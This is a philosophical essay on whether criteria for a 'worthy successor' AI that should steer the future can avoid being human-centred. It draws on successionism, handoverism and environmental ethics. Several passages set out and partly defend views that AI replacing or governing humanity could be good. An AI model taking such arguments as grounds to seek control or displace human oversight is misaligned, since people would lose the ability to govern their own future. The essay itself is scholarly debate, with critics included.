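# Whether criteria for a worthy AI successor can escape anthropocentrism

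## What a worthy successor is, and three things "anthropocentric" can mean

A worthy successor is an artificial mind, or a civilisation of such minds, good enough that humanity ought to let it steer the future. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcaster who runs the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, popularised the phrase and has defined it in two ways. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition by properties, in which a worthy successor has more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" more moral value. Elsewhere he defines it by a preference, saying that the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide where life goes next.

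A mind could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. It could exceed humanity in capability and survival on a planet where no human had ever lived, but the definition by preference requires a person who prefers it. A mind could also be enormously capable even though every human who met it would rather have someone else in charge. By using the word "subsequently", Faggella obscures this difference, because he treats moral value as following from capability.

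A criterion is a property that is supposed to make a successor worthy. Besides capability and survival, writers on the subject have proposed consciousness, complexity, moral growth and Faggella's "potentia", roughly all the powers a living thing uses to keep itself going. Faggella is interested in criteria partly because he thinks humanity will probably fade out soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). He thinks people will have little control over this but can perhaps still arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Someone who rejects this forecast can still ask what would make a successor worthy, but the question becomes much less urgent.

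### Who debates it

The dispute predates the phrase "worthy successor". In 2015 Elon Musk argued about the dangers of AI with Google co-founder Larry Page, and in April 2026 he described the argument to a federal jury in Oakland, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and that Page then called him a "speciesist". The courtroom account is Musk's alone. The term comes from animal ethics, where it means someone prejudiced in favour of their own species. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) explains it as someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future, while Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony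 vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains it as someone who cares more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. Axios' version is better because it includes sentience, and preferring humans to something that cannot feel is not prejudice.

Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" was in use by May 2024, when Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) devoted a segment to it. A Wired report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a later symposium called "Worthy Successor", which drew about a hundred guests to a mansion above the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not an AI that remains humanity's tool forever. A symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences covered the subject in September 2025.

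Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, lists 26 interviews in its Worthy Successor series. Some of the titles read like rival criteria. The economist Robin Hanson's episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", and the astrophysicist Martin Rees's is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But guests need not want humanity replaced. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher takes the successor to be a wiser civilisation, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly and find out what is good.

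It is hard to say how many people inside the AI companies hold such views. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, says belief in a worthy successor is one of several motives in the industry, along with optimism about humanity's prospects and a conviction that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. The subject reached a general readership in May 2026 with Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*.

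### Loss of control and replacement

Samuel calls the people in that title "AI successionists". Successionism is the view that handing the future to artificial minds would be acceptable or good, even if humans lose control or die out. The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the label in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), arguing that it draws attention to one small camp and away from a larger one. Successionists want new minds, built from scratch, to take humanity's place. On Torres's account, many more people in Silicon Valley reject that and want posthumans who were once human and have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres thinks the biological species would die out either way, because it would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted.

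That last step is a prediction about how posthumans would behave. Torres grants that someone can in theory hold a "coexistence view", on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay, but thinks this coexistence could not last. So the case for calling these people pro-extinctionists is weaker than the case for calling Page one, if Musk remembers the conversation correctly. But the distinction between built minds and transformed humans is a good one, and it explains why successionists need criteria. An uploaded grandchild has a claim on the future by descent, but if a mind was built from scratch by engineers, its claim has to rest on what it is like, unless being humanity's invention counts as a kind of descent.

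Some critics think no property could justify letting an AI replace humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay argues that, however admirable the llamas are, this differs in kind from humans evolving from apes, and that a future for humanity's descendants is preferable even if it contains less total value. It objects to choosing a successor when humanity could carry on, but accepts that building a worthy one would be worth attempting if extinction were nearly inevitable.

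The word "successionism" also conflates two losses, which critics of the view name separately. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. In a mild form, it recommends only that some institutions run on AI, perhaps because machines would be harder to bribe. In a strong form, it denies that humans should be the ones choosing and valuing, even about their own lives. Experiential successionism is about whose experience gives the world its moral worth. It holds that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or animals, could still be good and might be better than any human future.

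Loss of control and replacement can each happen without the other. Humans could live on for a million years as well-treated dependants of a machine government, having lost only their control. Replacement without loss of control is odder but possible. A last human generation might make every decision itself and freely choose to have no children and leave the planet to the minds it had designed.

The gap matters because much of the current argument is only about control. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander separates "true successionism" from "handoverism". True successionism is the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests. In handoverism, humans put their own interests first and conclude that trustworthy AIs in positions of power might serve those interests best. Alexander condemns true successionism and finds handoverism plausible. He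 argues that a state provides services such as public order, and that people already automate services when machines do them better. He asks the reader to imagine a presidential ballot with four human politicians and one AI that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and is closer to the voter's opinions than any of the four.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei compares it to the old argument for autocracy, that one ruler decides faster and better than a quarrelsome public. He answers that legitimacy and self-determination should never give way to efficiency. The two men differ over how much self-government is worth to people, but both assume that government exists for people, so neither needs a theory of what makes an artificial mind worthy in its own right.

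Experiential successionism needs criteria for a worthy successor, as does anyone who calls the replacement of humanity good and not merely inevitable. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts ideologies that present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Replacement could be inevitable and still be bad, so it is the claim of desirability that requires criteria. Critics also direct the charge of anthropocentrism at this claim.

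### Three senses of "anthropocentric"

"Anthropocentric" means centred on human beings, but this leaves open what is centred on them. Several people might all think, for example, that a coral reef should survive.

A diver values a reef for the number of species that live on it. She does so with a human brain and a human education, and quite possibly because bright moving things please animals like her. Her standard has a *human origin* because a human being chose it and holds it. Environmental ethicists call this kind of value "anthropogenic", a separate word that is useful because a standard can come from people without being about them. A count of species includes nothing about people, and it would be the same if nobody had ever swum there.

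Her friend ranks the reef's animals. He puts the octopus at the top because it solves puzzles and explores, and the coral at the bottom because it does neither. He doesn't benefit from the octopus, but his standard follows a *human model*, meaning that its content is copied from the human case, here from what he admires in people. A standard is human-modelled if it would have been different had humans been different. If people had been stationary filter-feeders that were good at building in limestone, the friend would presumably have put the coral first. Sharing a property with humans is not enough to meet this test. Humans have mass, but nobody would call a preference for heavy things anthropocentric.

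A hotel owner on the shore wants the reef to survive because it breaks the waves and brings in paying guests. Under her standard, *human benefit*, the reef is valuable because of what it does for humans or for human ends. If the town moved inland, she would no longer have her reason for wanting the reef to survive, but the diver and her friend would still have theirs.

A "human end" here has to be an aim *about* humans, such as their safety, their comfort or how the future will remember them. If it could be anything a human wants, the reef would serve a human end just by outliving the diver, because she wants it to. Everything that anyone values would then benefit humans by definition. Human benefit would not be a separate sense of "anthropocentric", and "human ends" would no longer distinguish the diver from the hotel owner.

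The same distinctions apply to artificial minds. Alexander's handoverism is openly anthropocentric in the human-benefit sense, since on this view the AI should govern if people would be better off for it. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) is just as plainly anthropocentric in the human-model sense. It holds that humans have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and suggests that if some catastrophe pushed humanity to the brink, it might be useful to envision a successor able to preserve that value and hand it down. What was valuable in people therefore sets the standard for the successor. The proposal may also be anthropocentric in the human-benefit sense, if part of the point is that humanity should leave an heir.

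Faggella's definitions are harder to classify. The one based on glad preference has a human origin by definition. His list of properties doesn't mention benefit to humans, and survival, which is on the list, isn't a specifically human trait, since bacteria are very good at it. Intelligence may be anthropocentric, because it is the trait humans are most proud of, and a species with other strengths might never have thought to list it.

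### Some terms from moral philosophy

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog is one and a thermostat is not. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel lists several candidates, including the capacity for pleasure and pain, sophisticated reasoning (which Kant favoured), and flourishing in activities such as intimate friendship. He points out that, on such views, a machine capable of vastly more happiness or vastly better reasoning than a person might have higher moral standing. But a mind that suffers has a claim to decent treatment, not to running the world, so being a moral patient is far from enough to make it a worthy successor.

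Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, someone who proposes a criterion is a little like a surveyor, who measures a mountain with human instruments and units but doesn't decide its height and can get it wrong. An essay from the research group Forethought discusses an uncomfortable possibility that realism allows: AIs might discover the moral truths, and these might turn out to be strange, alien and bad by the standards of current human values.

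Constructivism is the view that what is valuable depends on what valuers would endorse from their own practical standpoint, so value does not exist independently of them. The human origin of a criterion matters more on this view, because people's endorsement of it on reflection is part of what makes it correct for them. It still does not follow that they would endorse only things that resemble or benefit them. A diver who cares about the number of species, for example, might still care about it after careful reflection.

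People proposed every existing criterion for a worthy successor, so all of them have a human origin. Samuel asks to whom such criteria are valuable, which is a question about more than their origin. The question is whether humans' choosing a standard for future minds means it must also be copied from humans (a human model) or exist for their sake (human benefit).

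## The charge that every criterion serves humans in disguise

Critics of successionism suspect that any standard humans choose will end up serving humans, however cosmic it sounds. In steps, the charge runs:

1. Humans select the criterion that makes a successor worthy.
2. They select it by their own values.
3. Whatever satisfies a person's values serves that person.
4. So a worthy successor serves humans.

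This conclusion is awkward for a successionist. Faggella doesn't want an AI that remains humanity's tool, but if the argument is sound, he gets one anyway. The problem may be worse than that, because presumably nothing can serve people who have all died out. If a worthy mind must serve humans, then no mind could be worthy of a future without them, and anyone who looks forward to such a future for the successor's sake is contradicting himself.

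Sigal Samuel presses the charge in Vox by asking to whom the successor would be valuable. A successionist who answers "to us" seems to concede the charge. "To the universe" is no better unless he can explain how a universe values things. If he answers "to the successor itself", any machine that thought highly enough of itself would be worthy. He could also answer that the successor would be valuable without being valuable *to* anybody. A moral realist can believe this, but the answer requires an argument for moral realism first.

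"Valuable to" can mean two different things. A vaccine is valuable to a baby because it is good for him, even though he doesn't value it. A glacier may be valuable to a woman who will never see it because she cares whether it melts, even though it does nothing for her. Anyone who calls a mind valuable is valuing it, so the mind is valuable to someone in the second sense. It takes a further argument to show that it must also be good for someone.

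Rudolf Laine, another critic of successionism, asks what evidence supporters of a criterion have for it. He considers people with scientific training who find mathematics purer than anything on earth and come to think that this kind of abstract order is what gives a universe its worth. Laine accepts that a moral intuition can be evidence, but he doubts that these people really love mathematics more than life or children. His deeper objection is that when someone contemplates a proof and feels that it has value, her feeling is evidence that a brain contemplating mathematics has value, but not evidence about the value of mathematics without a brain to contemplate it.

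Laine's point is a good objection to anyone who wants to fill the galaxy with theorems that no one reads. As a general rule about evidence, though, it proves too much. A father looks at his sleeping daughter and feels that she matters. By the same reasoning, he has evidence only for the value of a father's brain looking at a daughter, and a good hologram would do just as well. Laine presumably doesn't believe that. He could plausibly answer that the daughter has experiences of her own and a theorem has none. But then he is relying not on the rule about evidence but on the belief that experience matters, which he also reached with a human brain.

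### Desires and their objects

The weakest step in the charge is from satisfying people's values to serving people. Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), found the same weakness in a very similar argument, when the debate was about forests and whales. In their reconstruction, values depend on how valuers rank things, valuers rank things according to their own interests, and valuers are humans, so values depend on human interests. The Routleys had never seen anyone state the argument with all its premises, but they thought it lay behind the common opinion that there is no coherent alternative to organising everything around what is good for people.

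The Routleys had some doubts about the claim that valuers are humans, since some valuers may not be human and some humans may not be valuers. But they mainly objected to the claim that valuers rank things by their own interests. Psychological egoists need a similar claim when they argue that people do what they prefer, that their preferences reflect their self-interest, and that everyone therefore acts only for their own benefit. Most philosophers believe they know what is wrong with this argument. The Routleys found it curious that the same philosophers did not object when it was applied to a whole species.

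The classic reply to the egoist comes from Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman who preached at the Rolls Chapel in London in the 1720s. In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*, Butler grants that every affection a man has is his own, as is the pleasure he gets from gratifying it, and that this is as true of love for a neighbour as it is of self-love. But if that were enough to make an affection self-love, nobody could act from anything else. People would then need new words for the difference between a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage and one who ruins himself to help a friend or hurt an enemy. The two men share only the fact that each acts on an inclination of his own.

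The two men differ in the object of their inclination. The object of self-love is one's own happiness, and a person moved by self-love wants other things only as a means to it. Butler thinks most desires are for some particular external thing itself, not for it as a means to happiness. He counts revenge and ambition among these desires, so a man who destroys himself out of hatred is, in Butler's sense, as disinterested as one who does it out of love.

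An engineer who wants the future to belong to kind and curious machines may have got that desire from her upbringing or from novels, but what she wants is a future for the machines. The charge infers that because the desire is hers, its fulfilment must be for her benefit. This inference is easier to accept because "satisfies" has two senses. A good meal satisfies a customer by making him better off, while the number 2 satisfies the equation *x* + 3 = 5 by meeting its condition, which need not benefit anyone. A successor can satisfy the engineer's values in the second sense, whether or not she gains anything.

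An egoist will reply that she is really after the pleasure of knowing that the machines will inherit the earth. Butler argues that people can take pleasure in getting a thing only if they already had an appetite for it, which is why they enjoy eating food and don't enjoy swallowing stones. This argument isn't conclusive, because some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of jasmine, come to people who weren't wanting anything, and an egoist can always say that the appetite for the thing was an appetite for pleasure all along.

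A better test is to offer the engineer a choice. She can have a successor that really is kind and curious, but die believing the project failed, or she can have a fraud and die believing it succeeded. If she wanted only the pleasure of believing she had succeeded, she should take the fraud. Some people would, but many probably would not, and a single honest refusal is enough to show that satisfying a person's values is not always the same as serving that person.

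But Butler was writing about individuals, and the charge is about a species. A soldier who dies for his country is unselfish but not impartial between countries. The engineer might also be unselfish and still ultimately care only about humans. The Routleys admit that it is harder to find uncontroversial cases of people acting against humanity's interests than against their own. They suggest the example of environmentalists who would leave a wilderness unmined even though many living humans would gain from mining it. Someone can always answer that the environmentalists are thinking of future humans.

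### A fish and a last man

Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995) has a better example. Edwin Pister, a biologist with California's fish and game department, spent years trying to save several desert fishes, including the thumb-sized Devil's Hole pupfish. Agricultural businesses were pumping away the groundwater it lived in. Pister and his allies took the case to the US Supreme Court and won. His colleagues, who mostly worked to supply anglers, kept asking him what good the fish was, and he eventually took to replying, "What good are you?" He could have guessed at a use, since pupfish can live in water several times saltier than the sea and their kidneys might have taught doctors something. But this wasn't why he wanted to save them, and he had struggled for a long time to get his real reason across.

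Callicott thinks the biosphere would work just as well without the pupfish, so the usual appeals to nature's services to humanity give no reason to protect the fish. The philosopher Bryan Norton nevertheless thinks that human interests, broadly understood, can justify protecting every species. Studying other species may make us better people, and Norton counts this as one of nature's services to us. Callicott answers by imagining Abraham Lincoln telling slave owners that abolition would give them a chance to improve their characters, which is true but doesn't explain why slavery was wrong.

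Callicott doesn't believe that the pupfish has value independently of everybody. He treats "value" as a verb first and a noun second. Subjects value things, and without subjects nothing would be valuable. But subjects can value a thing for its own sake as well as as a means, and humans can value species, lakes and the atmosphere for their own sake. Such value is anthropogenic but not anthropocentric. Applied to artificial minds, this view answers Samuel's question while conceding very little. The successor would be valuable to us because we would value it, but we would value it for its own sake.

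Holmes Rolston, another environmental philosopher, objects that on Callicott's theory a wild creature can be valuable *for* itself but not *in* itself, since humans are the source of all its value. Rolston finds it arrogant to suppose that the living world didn't matter until people valued it. He points out that lemurs value their own lives, even if they can't reflect on this. A plant competes for light and defends its life, and this life is good for the plant whether or not anyone is looking.

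Callicott responds that Rolston has freed value from human beings, and even from consciousness, but not from valuers altogether. If only stars and rocks remained, nothing would defend a good of its own, and Rolston agrees that his argument would then have no starting point. Callicott also thinks the argument protects the wrong things, because it gives value to individual shrubs and grubs, while environmentalists worry mostly about species, ecosystems and oceans.

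Neither theory supports the charge. If Rolston is right, a successor with a good of its own would have some value before any human assessed it, although being worthy of the future would take much more. If Callicott is right, its value would depend on valuers, who might all be human at first, but they could still value it for its own sake. Rolston's objection does raise a real worry, though. Humans can withdraw value that they confer, and if they die out, it isn't obvious what happens to that value.

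In his best-known thought experiment, from the 1973 paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental Ethic?*, Richard Routley imagines that the last man on earth, having survived the collapse of everything, destroys every animal and plant he can reach. He may do it painlessly, and no human will be left to mind. Routley thought Western ethics rested on the principle that people may do as they please so long as they don't harm other people or irreparably harm themselves. The last man does nothing wrong by that principle, but most people who hear the story feel sure that he acts wrongly.

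Their disapproval can't come from calculating human benefit, because there is none. But it may be only a habit, formed in a world where people who burn down forests usually do hurt somebody. Or it may be disgust at the man himself. Wanton destruction is ugly in a person even if what he destroys is worthless, and a concern about how humans behave would still be a concern about humans.

The story is easy to amend so that the last man's character doesn't matter. If he dies peacefully in his garden and an asteroid sterilises the planet a week later, many people will still think it a terrible pity, although nobody has behaved badly. The suspicion about habit is harder to remove, and an intuition about the asteroid is evidence of what people value, not proof that trees have value without people. But the charge depends on a claim about what satisfies human values and whom that serves, so testing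 it requires evidence of what people value.

Callicott probably doesn't have to say that the asteroid destroys nothing of value, even though the last valuer of the relevant kind is already dead. A woman can care today whether her executor will keep a promise after her death, and it would be strange to tell her that the promise will stop mattering when she dies. In the same way, people alive now can value forests that will outlive them. The Routleys make a similar point about their own theory of value, in which the valuers who rank a situation don't have to exist in it. People can therefore judge a world with no people in it to be good without contradiction.

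The most radical successionists are talking about a world without humans. Suppose the last human can switch off the machines around her as she dies. She has good reason to believe that they lead rich lives, which will continue if she leaves them running, but they will never do anything for her or any other human. If she leaves them running because their lives are good for them, she acts on a criterion that has a human origin but serves no human.

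### True but trivial, or striking but false

The charge depends on what "serves" means. If it means only that things turn out as a human's criterion requires, then every worthy successor serves humans, because humans chose the criterion. But such a successor could still ignore people, or outlive them by a billion years. This sense also removes the contradiction that threatened successionism, because the world can turn out as people wanted even after they have died and can no longer benefit from it.

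If "serves" means "benefits", the conclusion would be remarkable, since it would make every proposed successor a tool for human benefit. But satisfying people's values doesn't necessarily benefit them, as the engineer and the woman with the switch both show. Routley and Routley describe the argument about nature as wavering between "paradox and platitude". The argument about successors wavers in much the same way, and it persuades people mainly because they don't separate the two senses of "serves".

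The Routleys have a further argument against the view that things can be valuable only by serving people. Anyone who holds this view must think that the good of people is itself valuable, or there would be no point in serving it. If it is valuable because it serves something else, the same question arises about that. If it is valuable for its own sake, then they already accept that something can be valuable without serving anything. They may have excellent reasons for valuing only the good of humans in this way, but they can't say that the logic of valuing requires it, because other people can value a reef or a machine for its own sake too.

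Some criteria for a worthy successor do serve humans openly, as in Scott Alexander's handoverism, and others may do so without their proponents noticing. Whether a criterion serves humans depends on its content, not on whether a human proposed it.

### Bias and the problem of reasons

Part of the charge remains serious. People who choose a standard for future minds are quite likely to base it on their own traits. The Routleys discuss how philosophers have used rationality to separate humans from animals. They write that once the doctrine of a uniquely human soul had gone, calling oneself "rational" was often little more than self-congratulation. They ask why the ability to do logic should earn a creature moral consideration when the ability to mix concrete does not, given that concrete is far more conspicuous in modern society than reason. They think privileged groups typically overrate whatever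 they happen to be good at.

They went through more than thirty such traits, including language, a sense of shame, knowing that one will die, and the ability to make jokes. To justify human chauvinism, a trait would have to belong to all normal humans and to nothing else, and it would have to explain why creatures without it were fit to be mere instruments. They judged that none of the traits passed. A criterion for a worthy successor, by contrast, is meant to let a non-human qualify, so it doesn't fail just because non-humans might have the trait. But anyone who proposes intelligence or moral growth as the criterion still has to explain why that trait matters, beyond the fact that humans have it and are proud of it.

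The bias doesn't show that a criterion is wrong. Kindness may be good even though humans are proud of it. It would be odd if a species had no good qualities, or never noticed the ones it had. But if a criterion is modeled on humans, there is reason to check whether its defenders have anything to support it besides familiarity.

A successor might not share the criterion by which humans chose it. Suppose people hand the future to a successor because it is conscious, and a thousand years later it considers redesigning itself without consciousness in order to run faster. The fact that humans valued consciousness explains their choice, but it doesn't obviously give the successor a reason to stay conscious. A moral realist can say that consciousness is good regardless of who values it, and that the successor would be making a mistake. A constructivist may have to admit that the reason to value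 consciousness only ever applied to creatures like us. This problem is practical as well as philosophical, because by then the successor is in charge. If nothing about the criterion could persuade the successor, it may not keep the property that made it worthy.

The same gap causes trouble for successionists when they dismiss attachment to one's own species as parochial, as they often do. If complexity, for example, is only something that certain humans like, then someone who prefers grandchildren to complexity is no more parochial than they are. Her preference is also a human one, and much more common. To claim more authority for their preference than for hers, successionists need a reason that doesn't depend on being human, or at least on being the sort of human they are. Evolutionary debunking arguments and Bernard Williams's doubts about any cosmic point of view are both attempts to show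 that they can't have such a reason.

### Motives for believing in a successor

A belief can benefit the people who hold it even if the thing they believe in never would. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes a tension for people who build AI. Most of them know the arguments that minds much more capable than ours would be hard to control, yet they work every day on making AI more capable, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. Kulveit also lists sadness at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and a long experience of technology making life better, which conflicts with the warnings.

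As people recombine ideas and pass them on, Kulveit expects a combination that relieves this discomfort to spread whether or not it is true. Belief in a worthy successor would relieve it very well, because it casts the builder as a hero and the future as good. Its ingredients already include contempt for humans as mere apes, the idea that AIs are our children, and the success of movements against racism, which makes it easy to present loyalty to humanity as another prejudice. Chatbots may also help the belief spread, since a persona that claims to be conscious can lead people to protect it.

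Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets its truth aside and leaves his counterarguments to a short appendix. One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write nearly the same essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit accepted that he should have used several examples. The reader is partly right about the symmetry, because saving the world from AI is also a heroic role, and believing that one has it can be just as flattering.

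Kulveit's account should affect how far people trust a successionist's word. If the head of an AI company reports that he has reflected for years and finds machines worthier than people, his stake in that opinion is a reason to discount it. But if he offers an argument, his stake has no bearing on how good the argument is. And even if every successionist believed in a worthy successor purely for comfort, the comfort would come from the belief. The successor's consciousness or moral growth, if it had any, would still do nothing for them, so Kulveit's account doesn't support the claim that every criterion serves humans.

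### Heirs that are meant to resemble us

The word "disguise" doesn't fit some proposals. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça openly set out to preserve human value in case the planet becomes uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They don't want to hasten this disaster, and in reply to one critic they explain that they aren't recommending extinction on the grounds that people are imperfect.

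In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça propose robots with human-like habits of thought as humanity's heirs. They rule out uploading human minds as too difficult. Instead, they would instruct an AI system until it had the behavioural dispositions typical of human beings and as much knowledge as possible.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls the plan for AI heirs an insurance policy and asks whether it is worth the effort. That effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, including through AI safety work, because an AI that had destroyed humanity could easily interfere with the plan. The runaway AI in the usual stories is also a powerful tool pursuing a badly chosen goal, and such a tool would make a poor heir. But Erler accepts that prevention may fail and that it could be irresponsible to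 have no plan for that case.

Erler's main doubt is about the value of the heirs, because Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that they might have no subjective experience. He asks how many people would want extra decades of life as a kind of unaware sleepwalker, even if they became superb pianists. He thinks few would, and he doubts that a planet of unconscious machines would be worth much either, however brilliant they became. He therefore suggests reading the proposal as an argument for *conscious* heirs that inherit humanity's better qualities.

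The word "better" matters here because typical human dispositions include cruelty and a tendency to panic, which presumably nobody wants to preserve for their own sake. Somebody has to use human judgement to decide which parts of humanity are worth copying. Lavazza and Vilaça can accept this. Calling their criterion anthropocentric describes what they propose, and the description becomes an objection only when someone has claimed that their criterion isn't anthropocentric.

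### Four questions for any criterion

The people behind most other criteria do claim to be doing something else, and a few questions will show how far they succeed.

1. *Who benefits if a successor meets the criterion?* The answer may be living humans, the successor, or nobody. If humanity died out the day after the handover and the criterion mattered just as much as before, then it wasn't there for humanity's benefit. Aims such as being remembered need a separate check, because they are about humans and can outlast them.

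2. *Does its content come from the human case?* It helps to imagine what octopuses would have put in its place, or creatures that live in colonies and have no individual ambitions.

3. *What reason could it give a non-human?* The non-human might be the successor itself, deciding whether to keep the property that people admired in it. It might also be some other mind that never had the property and has managed perfectly well.

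4. *What happens when it conflicts with human verdicts?* The Routleys, in a footnote, imagine a boat with room for one more passenger and a choice between Adolf Hitler and a wombat that has led a decent and kindly life. A rule that always puts humans first requires saving Hitler, and the Routleys would take the wombat. If the defenders of a criterion revise it whenever it produces a result like that, then their verdicts are the real standard, and the criterion is a summary of them. If they refuse ever to revise it, they need a very good reason to trust it over nearly everyone's judgement, including their own.

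## Consciousness as a criterion

The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks that whether a machine future would be worth having depends on whether the machines are conscious. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and Mario Livio suggest that organic intelligence like ours may be a brief phase before electronic minds take over and go on evolving for billions of years. If those minds are what philosophers call "zombies", which act as though they had an inner life but have none, Rees and Livio find the prospect bleak. If they are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". Rees and Livio reject the view that the question is merely verbal, like asking whether submarines swim. It does seem to matter more than that, because people have proposed AI, unlike submarines, as a successor to humanity.

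Being conscious in this sense means having any experiences at all, such as the pain a dog feels when it has a thorn in its paw. The thorn presumably has no experiences.

Faggella expressed the same idea with an image at the New York symposium. According to Vox, he described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. AI might carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. The image makes humanity easy to replace, because someone who cares about a flame doesn't mind which torch it burns on. But lighting one torch from another passes on the same fire. If people died out and machines became conscious, each person's experiences would end with that person, and the machines' experiences would be new. So the image persuades only those who already think that the amount of experience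 matters and that it makes no difference whose it is.

Consciousness can't be enough to make a successor worthy, though it would be on a literal reading of Rees's view. Caligula was conscious, and hamsters probably are. Rees and Livio have in mind machines that far outstrip us, which rules out hamsters, but a brilliant machine could still be cruel or in permanent agony. Rees himself seems to want more than bare experience. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella sums up their interview by saying that for Rees the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse and potent future. A more defensible version of the criterion is that a successor must have experiences, and mostly good ones, whatever else it needs.

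This version doesn't serve humans, because the machines would be the ones to benefit and their happiness would matter just as much with no humans left. It is harder to tell whether the content of the criterion comes from the human case, because that depends on how anyone knows that experience matters. The best answer available to a successionist doesn't mention humans.

### The argument from introspection

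A child who burns her hand doesn't need a moral theory to find out that something bad has happened. Some philosophers build a whole theory of value on discoveries like hers. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, quotes Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's claim, from a book of 2016, that intrinsic goodness and badness "just are felt qualities". On Rawlette's view, people get the very concept of goodness from feeling good. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, defends a similar view, mostly in terms of pleasure, though he means it to cover pain equally. Put in terms of pain, the argument runs:

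1. When a person attends to her own pain, she learns what it is like, and part of what she learns is that it is bad.
2. Attending to experience in this way is a reliable source of beliefs about experience.
3. If badness is part of what her pain is like, it is part of what anyone's pain is like.
4. What an experience is like doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.
5. So pain is objectively bad in any creature that feels it.

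Sinhababu compares the goodness of pleasure with the volume of a sound. Someone who attends to her experience of hearing a trumpet notices that it has a volume, and she should expect other people's experiences of sound to have a volume too, although she will never have those experiences herself. He grants that it may be hard to tell which animals or stranger beings hear or feel pleasure. But he holds that if they do feel pleasure, it is good, just as any sound they hear has a volume.

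Sinhababu (2024), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, supports the second step with Galileo, who had reason to trust his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it worked on distant things on earth. Introspection gives people true beliefs about how loud or bright their experiences are, so Sinhababu thinks they should also trust it about pleasure. The fourth step may seem odd, since people call experience "subjective", but he replies that the word here means "internal to the mind" and doesn't mean that the facts depend on attitudes. For example, a man who is too proud to admit that his tooth hurts is wrong about whether it hurts.

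Sinhababu goes further, concluding that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He considers the sources of other moral beliefs unreliable, partly because evolution shaped them for survival and partly because people have disagreed so widely, even about whether genocide is permissible. If he is right, no other criterion competes with consciousness, because complexity or growth could be valuable only as a way of producing good experiences.

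Rudolf Laine's complaint about mathematics doesn't apply here, because the value in question is that of the feeling itself. Anyone can discover that burns hurt without having heard of human beings. If octopuses feel pain, an octopus has the same evidence as the child.

### From "bad for me" to "bad"

One problem with the comparison to volume is that the child may discover only that the burn is bad *for her*. By the same reasoning, she can infer that burns are bad for other children, and for crabs and machines if they can feel. But it doesn't follow that anyone else has reason to regret those burns, just as a shopkeeper's losses are bad for him but may please his rival.

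A defender can answer that "for me" is not part of the feeling. Suppose a patient wakes from an operation in terrible pain and can't remember who she is. She can know that the pain is bad without working out whose it is. Losing money, by contrast, is bad only because of what it does to somebody's life. If badness is part of the pain itself, as volume is part of a sound, then it is present wherever the pain is.

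This is a good reply, but it shows only that the badness of pain isn't tied to a particular person. Someone can accept that and still not care about another's pain, just as a hiker three valleys away can accept that a noise in an empty valley is loud without caring about it. A philosopher who calls pain bad in the sense that matters for ethics has to explain why it concerns those who don't feel it.

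Sinhababu's explanation relies on the accuracy of feelings, not on everyone having a reason to act. He defines the good as whatever *should please* every possible being that has moral feelings such as hope or horror. He thinks these feelings represent the world much as sight does, so they should be accurate. But different creatures hope for very different things, and if accuracy meant matching whatever usually causes a hope, or whatever one's culture approves of, there would be nothing that all of them should hope for. He therefore proposes that a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object, as a portrait is accurate when it looks like the sitter. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when the thing hoped for is pleasure. It would follow that everyone should hope for pleasure, whoever has it.

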